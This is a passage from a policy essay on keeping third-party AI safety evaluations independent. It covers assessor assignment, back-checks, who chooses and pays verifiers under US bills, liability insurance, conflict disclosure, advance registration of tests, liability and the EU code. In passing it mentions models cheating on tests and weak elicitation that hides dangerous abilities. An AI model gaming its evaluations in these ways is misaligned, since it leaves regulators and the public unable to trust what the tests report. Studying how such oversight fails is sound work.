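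Developers will have some fair objections to particular assessors, such as one that works closely with a rival. As a compromise, the developer could strike one name from the list before the draw. Suppose the list has four honest assessors whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the developer knows in advance how each will err. If it could choose freely, it would pick the most lenient, whose error would average 1.03 standard deviations in its favour. If it can only strike the strictest, the errors of the other three average 1.03 divided by 3, or 0.34. Striking one name thus gives the developer about a third of the advantage of free choice. The advantage is smaller if the developer has to guess how the assessors will err.

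Skills and time are harder to deal with. An organisation that studies deception in AI models cannot take over a test of laboratory safety, so the fund would have to draw assessors separately within each subject. Assessors also need weeks to learn how a company's systems work, so a new draw every few months would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where the first audit is costly. A fixed three-year term without renewal would let assessors use what they learn for longer and leave them with no future contract to protect. Koivula and Tlaie point out that long partnerships create dependence, so the term would still have to end.

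Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment with forensic experts showed that random assignment does not remove allegiance. But those experts believed they were working for one party, whereas an assessor paid by a fund might think of the fund as the client. Nobody has tested this with AI evaluators.

### What a back-check of a model evaluation would repeat

In Gujarat, a second team did back-checks by repeating the first team's measurement at the same chimney. A regulator could back-check an AI evaluation at three levels, each of which would catch a different problem.

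| Back-check | What the second team does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recount | Works out the scores again from the records of each attempt | Miscounting, missed cheating, results left out |
| Repeat | Runs a sample of the tests again with the same set-up | Invented results, lucky runs |
| Stronger test | Runs the sample with more time, better tools and more computing | Weak elicitation |

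A recount takes little work and would have caught a mistake like the survey answer that Anthropic miscounted. But a recount or an exact repeat will confirm a low score that came from a poor set-up, so the stronger test is the most useful for dangerous abilities. It needs the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep a copy available after release.

The second team also has to allow for luck. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of attempts, and two honest teams each make *n* independent attempts, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

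√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a success rate of 20% and 100 attempts behind each score, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 5.7 percentage points. The scores will differ by more than 11 points by chance about one time in twenty, so a back-check of that size could not expose an assessor who had biased the score by 5 points. With 2,000 attempts behind each score, a gap of more than 2.5 points would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

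Back-checks are also less reliable when an assessor writes few reports. If an auditor invents ten readings, a random back-check of 20% of readings has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. But an AI assessor may write only two reports a year, and a regulator that repeated one report in five would have a 64% chance of checking neither. It would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every report, without telling the assessor or the developer in advance which ones.

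Accuracy pay would be harder to copy for AI, because pollution has a physical value that both teams measure with the same standard equipment. If an AI assessor earned a bonus for matching the back-check, and both teams used the same weak set-up, the bonus would reward the assessor for missing the same abilities as the back-check. The regulator should use the stronger test as the benchmark and penalise errors in both directions. Even then, the bonus would suit scores better than judgements, because two teams can disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing without either being careless.

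### Who chooses and pays under current laws and bills

The most popular design in American legislatures comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and others. A government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, which compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that in current versions, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

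| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Developer | Law since May 2026; pilot starts July 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | Developer | In House committee in September 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, from accredited verifiers | Developer | Reported to have failed in 2026 |
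| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Law; annual audits from 2028 |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Britain's is in operation |
| Common fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Proposal |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably the insurer | Developer, through its premium | Proposal |

Connecticut has gone furthest with licensed verifiers. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described the scheme as a pilot to evaluate third-party checks on compliance with state AI and data privacy laws. Governor Ned Lamont signed the final bill in May 2026. The pilot will start on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, and will run for four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*.

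Developers do not have to take part. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of law, those whose products pass get a seal of approval and some help in court if someone sues them. A university institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. If the institute paid for back-checks of a random sample of the verifiers' findings, it could measure how much those findings favour the clients. Seal counts and company satisfaction surveys alone would provide little evidence of accuracy.

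California's SB 813 proposed a bigger reward for developers, protection from liability if they met standards set by an accredited private body. Some accounts say the bill passed in September 2026, but AI Frontiers reports that it failed in that session, so its status needs checking against the official record before anyone relies on it as law. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

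The FRONTIER Act would be compulsory and would have two levels. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety policies. Neither party could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result, which would ban "success fees" like those AECOM received for some American toll roads. A developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year.

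Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes before the government saw it, unless the verifier chose to show the developer a draft. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, and a government auditor would report annually on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

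Under the bill, the department could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which is close to a back-check. But these checks would not be random or routine, and the bill does not require a different verifier to carry them out. The department would learn little if it asked the original verifier to validate its own work.

The bill's chances of passing are uncertain. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee that September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support the same month, but McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) reported that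 the House then left Washington until after the November elections. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) welcomes the bill as a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification.

When a government institute does the assessment, the developer neither chooses nor pays the assessor. The institute still needs the developer's cooperation unless a law compels access, and Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A government also has its own interests in the result, so it would be just as useful to have an independent body recheck the institute's work.

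### Whether developers should choose

Supporters of licensed verifiers say that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. They argue that private verifiers should set better standards and update them faster because they are closer to the work and have to compete. The point about government's limits is plausible, but it only supports using private assessors. The regulator or a fund could hire the same experts without letting developers pick them.

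Competition among assessors rewards whatever the buyer wants, so it doesn't by itself make assessments accurate. Gujarat's auditors competed hard, and factories bought audits for less than it cost to take the measurements. If a fund or a regulator were the buyer, the same competition could reward accuracy.

There are better arguments for client choice. A developer knows which parts of its system are unusual and who has the skills to test them, and it may share more with an assessor it trusts. Some clients also choose strict assessors, as Erinc and Pettinicchio found among companies hiring auditors. Developers can also move quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, and by mid-November it had signed with four. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have up to a year after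 the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

A developer can keep most of these advantages without making the final choice of assessor. It could describe the skills an assessment needs, object to an assessor for stated reasons and continue to hire its own evaluators for early tests. An assessor it didn't choose could then carry out the assessment that determines whether a model passes a legal threshold.

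The case against letting developers choose their verifier is strongest when they can try several and hide the results they don't like. If a company could get an opinion from all five of Connecticut's verifiers and publish only the best, the published opinion would be 1.16 standard deviations too favourable on average, even if every verifier were honest. Connecticut could prevent this by making companies register their choice of verifier before the work starts.

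Reputation may keep audits honest where a few large firms dominate the market, but many AI assessors are small. Even where large firms dominate, Duflo and colleagues note that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. The developer would have to buy cover for harm its models might cause, and the insurer would risk its own capital on its assessment of that harm. A verifier can keep a client by being too lenient, but an insurer that did the same would charge too little and have to pay the claims.

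An insurer has good reason to pay for a careful assessment rather than a flattering one, because it undercharges if it underestimates the risk. Suppose a policy covers losses up to $10 billion. If the chance of a full claim is 0.1% a year, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year on average. If the true chance is 1%, the average is $100 million, and an insurer that believed the lower figure would undercharge by $90 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee.

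The incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If a model causes $1 trillion of damage, the same insurer still pays only $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the separate accidents that car insurers deal with. One failure could lead to claims on many policies at once and bankrupt the insurer before it had paid them all.

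Because such disasters are rare, an insurer's managers could collect premiums and bonuses for years and leave before anyone discovered that the price was too low. Regulators would have to make insurers hold enough capital, and would need their own estimate of the risk to know how much is enough.

Developers would probably still choose their insurer, and the cheapest offer would tend to come from the one that had underestimated the risk most, which is the winner's curse again. Experienced insurers can raise their prices to allow for this, and an insurer that doesn't loses its own money. However, an insurer that passed most of the risk on to other companies would have less reason to care whether the assessment was right, much like a mortgage lender that sold its loans.

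## Disclosure, advance registration and liability

Most current laws and bills let developers keep hiring their own assessors. Some safeguards leave this arrangement in place but are meant to expose the client's influence, limit its choices or penalize distorted results. The most common is disclosure, which is popular partly because it doesn't require anyone to give up the conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call it the one constant in policies on such conflicts.

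### Advisers who disclosed a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure helps the person taking the advice. They recruited 147 students to value six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator.

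In one version of the experiment, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned up to $5.50 when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of those two versions saw the conflict disclosed in large bold type under the advice, and estimators in the other were not told about it.

| Average over six jars worth $18.16 on average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
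|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their advice by about $3 over their private estimate, and those with a disclosed conflict by about $7. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, and one who has given a warning may feel less guilty about misleading someone. Estimators trusted the advice less after the warning, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors were significantly larger with disclosure, though the fall in their earnings narrowly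 missed statistical significance.

The coin jars were a flawed test because most people undervalued them. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted the inflated advice could end up further from the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered.

Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, acknowledges this problem and describes a second experiment that avoided it, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew what similar homes had sold for, worked with the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advice averaged $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed, or 24% and 34% too high. This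 time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, and discounting tended to make their estimates more accurate.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that disclosing a conflict of interest hurts readers when advisers respond by exaggerating more than readers discount the advice. It also found that people discount biased advice better when they see it next to unbiased advice.

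Results from later experiments differ on how general the effect is. In some, feedback, sanctions or professional norms weakened it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure has looked best in experiments that made the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own finding, but the point is reasonable, since few real advisers lie so obviously. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

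Disclosure can also deter people from taking on conflicts they would have to admit. Loewenstein and Sah later found that advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so when they had to disclose it. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on laws that make public what drug companies pay doctors. After a Massachusetts law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but the drop included cheap generics as well as branded drugs. A 2012 federal law barely changed average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

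### Conflict statements and redaction notices

An AI evaluator has more to lose than an anonymous student in a coin-jar experiment. Critics such as Gyges and Bak-Coleman read conflict statements closely and publish what they find. Such public criticism may stop disclosure from backfiring.

Readers of an AI report have a harder job than the estimators, who knew which way their adviser leaned and still corrected too little. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, but a reader can't learn from this how much those ties affected the conclusions, or be confident about the direction. Cain argues that disclosure works only if readers can judge the size of the influence and correct for it, and if the disclosure itself does no harm. A list of ties alone doesn't give readers enough information to judge the size.

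A more useful statement would list the judgements that the conflicted person made and say whether the conclusion holds without them. Better still, a colleague or outsider without that conflict could repeat the closest of those judgements, and the report could print both answers. Readers could then compare the two side by side, which helped in the 2011 experiments.

Redaction notices have a similar weakness. If readers learn only that a company removed evidence, some may assume it was damning and others that it was reassuring. The assessor knows which and can often reveal this safely, for instance by stating whether a conclusion would look stronger, weaker or about the same with the evidence restored. METR's notices already indicate whether findings depend on redacted material.

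An assessor may also accept a cut it should have fought because it has warned the reader about it. This is the moral licence that Cain and colleagues describe, though nobody has tested for it with AI evaluators. A good rule would treat the warning as a record of the cut and still require a reason for the cut.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Advance registration is meant to prevent a different kind of manipulation, choosing what to report after seeing the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). From about 2000, researchers had to register such trials in a public database and name a primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment.

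| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, not registered in advance | Published from 2000, registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 2,000. Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials could have looked successful, which is not far from the earlier rate.

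Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- Later trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments, a harder test than a placebo. But the share using placebos hardly changed, at 60% before and 64% after.
- Drug companies might have lost influence. But they contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.
- Researchers might have buried fewer failures. But almost all trials of this size reach publication.
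- Fewer good drugs might have been left to test. But most of the treatments had already passed earlier trials.
- Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.

The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

More demanding outcome measures may also explain part of the fall, but not most of it. About half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving lives. Only four of the later trials did. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

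Because none of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* found that registered psychology studies had larger samples than unregistered ones but no lower share of positive results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that positive findings tend to be rarer in "registered reports", a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Both findings would make sense if registration worked mainly where someone compared the plan with the final paper.

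Many researchers also ignored the rules for years. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials that were registered at all rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015.

### What an AI evaluation would register

Under advance registration, the client or assessor would file an entry before testing began, and a regulator or another body outside the company would keep the register.

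| Entry | Example | Choice it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fixed copy of the release candidate, with refusals switched off | Testing an early copy, or one that refuses dangerous requests |
| Question | Can the model help a criminal group break into a company network? | Advertising a narrow test as a general finding |
| Tests | 70 named tasks, all of which count | Dropping the tasks with awkward scores |
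| Elicitation budget | Five attempts per task, 50 million tokens each, four weeks of staff time | Stopping once the score looks convenient |
| Pass mark | The upper end of the 95% range must be below 20% | Choosing a threshold, or a reading of it, afterwards |
| Publication date | 30 days after testing ends, whatever the result | Delay or silence |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already proposes a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, including what they measured, how they ran the tests and how the results affected decisions. A register could use many of the same headings, filled in before testing. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that evaluators should state which users a test represents.

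Registering tests in advance makes it harder for a developer to report only its most favorable result. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20% on each of five sets of dangerous tasks, and the assessor makes 100 attempts at each set. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of four percentage points, so the lowest of the five will average a little over 15%. A developer that picked that set afterwards and reported only its score would look safely below an 18% threshold. If it had registered all five, readers would see that the average was about 20%.

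The pass mark should include a rule for treating uncertainty as well as a number. For example, a rule filed in advance would have settled whether Anthropic needed a best estimate below its factor-of-two threshold or strong evidence that the true value was below it.

Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine, because a developer can run most tests overnight and then register the ones that went well, while a drug company cannot secretly run a five-year trial before registering it. Registration should therefore be due before the model finishes training, or an assessor should pick some tests that the developer hasn't seen. The register could also require developers to list earlier runs of the same tests, with a penalty for leaving any out.

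Some entries would be sensitive, because a list of test questions about weapons is itself dangerous and a rival would like to know when a new model is due. For these, the developer could at first publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the entry, and release the full entry later. Changing even one word would change the code, so outsiders could check that nobody had edited the entry.

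Assessors should be able to change a registered method if the testing software crashes or a model turns out to be cheating, as long as they add a dated note explaining why. Registration would not stop a client from choosing a weak test at the start, but it would let critics object before there was a result to defend.

### When an assessor can be sued

A client can sue an assessor whose work falls below the standard in their contract. That right does little to protect outsiders, and a client that wanted a flattering report has little reason to sue over one.

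Courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue over careless reports. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an accountants' certificate for a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court would not hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, because a careless mistake could then expose them to liability "to an indeterminate class", but it left them open to a claim for fraud. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords similarly decided that a company's auditors owed no general duty to people who bought its shares. An outsider's case is stronger if the assessor knew who would rely on the report and for what purpose.

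Under American securities law, an expert who lets a company use their report in its share registration document can also be liable to investors if that part is misleading, unless the expert had investigated and reasonably believed it was accurate. Investors in Clem7 likewise sued over a forecast that the sponsors had printed in a share offer. AI evaluators should therefore think hard before letting a client quote their report in a prospectus.

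A ship survey may be the closest legal parallel to an AI safety evaluation. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor first recommended permanent repairs to a ship with a cracked hull, then let it sail with temporary ones after the shipowners objected. The ship sank, and the House of Lords refused to make the surveyor's organisation pay the owners of the lost cargo, partly because judges feared that liability would make such bodies more defensive. Courts are more willing to protect people from injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger. It is uncertain how courts would treat someone hurt by a wrongly cleared AI model, particularly if a criminal had used it.

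An example illustrates the judges' worry about defensiveness. Suppose an evaluator would owe $50 million if it cleared a model that then caused harm, but would lose only $500,000 of future work if it refused to clear the model. It gains by refusing whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. If the harm would cost society $1 billion and delay would cost $100 million, release is worthwhile up to a 10% chance of harm. The evaluator would therefore refuse to clear models with a 1% to 10% chance of harm, even though society would benefit from their release. It might also add so many caveats that its report reached no clear conclusion, or decline to evaluate the riskiest models, which most need outside scrutiny.

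A sensible rule would punish careless or dishonest work but not honest misjudgements. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditors who follow established practice, provided that victims still have someone to sue. The FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity is broader. Another compromise would be to cap liability at some multiple of the assessor's fee, which would still penalise negligence but would not bankrupt a small nonprofit over one error. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen if a favourable report shielded a developer from lawsuits and the assessor was immune too.

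### Who can speak up

Whistleblower law protects people from retaliation by an employer, so it often doesn't cover outside evaluators. California's SB 53 covers a developer's own employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An embedded evaluator may work alongside them and read the same files but be employed by someone else. British law covers many contract workers, which allowed Stephen Cresswell to bring his case against HS2 Ltd. EU law goes further by protecting people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

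Any protection an individual has usually doesn't extend to the assessing organisation. If a developer responds to a harsh report by withholding its next model, no employee has lost a job and there may be no claim to bring to a tribunal. Researchers who test models without an invitation are more exposed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing access or facing legal threats.

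A contract can fill part of this gap. Charnock and colleagues want agreements for embedded evaluators to cover legal protection as well as access, security and independence. They add that a developer could undermine the assessment if it has too much control over evaluators' notes. The contract could let an evaluator report a serious danger to a named regulator despite any duty of confidentiality, and require the developer to give reasons if it ends access early.

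### AEF-1, clause by clause

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that includes a checklist. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, founded and chairs the forum. Transluce also evaluates models, so it helps set a standard that applies to its own work.

| Subject | What AEF-1 asks | Pressure left open |
|---|---|---|
| Control (section 2.2) | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a rival developer |
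| Conflicts in general (section 2.4) | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts | The evaluator decides what counts as a conflict |
| Shares (section 2.4(3)) | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | The stake itself remains allowed |
| Staff (section 2.4(5)) | Whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Job talks, recent employment and past consulting |
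| Family and donors | No specific question about a sibling's shares or a donor's investments | Loyalty to relatives and funders |
| Access | Conditions for the current evaluation | Fear of losing the next model |

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of the gap in disclosure about staff. A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its report about four companies including OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the recent job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither case shows that anyone altered a result, and people who have worked at a developer may know best where to look for problems, but listing the dates of their work for OpenAI would have let readers judge for themselves.

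Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 takes 19 pages to do a worse job than medical journals do in about one. The length is a weak objection, since an evaluation inside a company raises issues that a journal article does not. It is fairer to say that the general duty to disclose already covers most of these ties, but that the checklist should have listed them by name. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic even without such an item on the checklist.

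The bodies that write treatment guidelines for American heart specialists treat a tie to a rival manufacturer as a conflict of interest. Someone with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule, letting a conflicted employee explain the technical evidence while others decide what the report concludes.

A checklist for a single evaluation cannot remove an evaluator's fear of not being hired for the next one. In its September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would partly address this. If a company then dropped its harshest evaluator, the others would still be inside and could report the departure.

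### The EU code of practice

AEF-1 mostly sets conditions for the evaluator, while the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI puts duties on developers. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must internally test models that may pose "systemic risk" (risk on a large scale) and have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if it looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer that offered a low fee and harsh terms might qualify for this second exception because suitable evaluators turned it down. The AI Office could guard against this by asking which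 evaluators the company approached and what it offered them.

The code is stronger on what happens after release. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing this last version helps evaluators avoid low scores that come only from refusals. Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise against technical retaliation gives evaluators some protection from losing their accounts over an unwelcome finding, which AEF-1 cannot provide.

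The code is vaguer about how much access evaluators need before release. It asks for adequate access, but a developer and an evaluator may disagree over whether that means an ordinary connection to the finished model or access to its internal workings. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about who counts as qualified and independent. Developers still choose the evaluators, but after release they must publish their selection criteria, so a rejected applicant can at least compare its record with those criteria.
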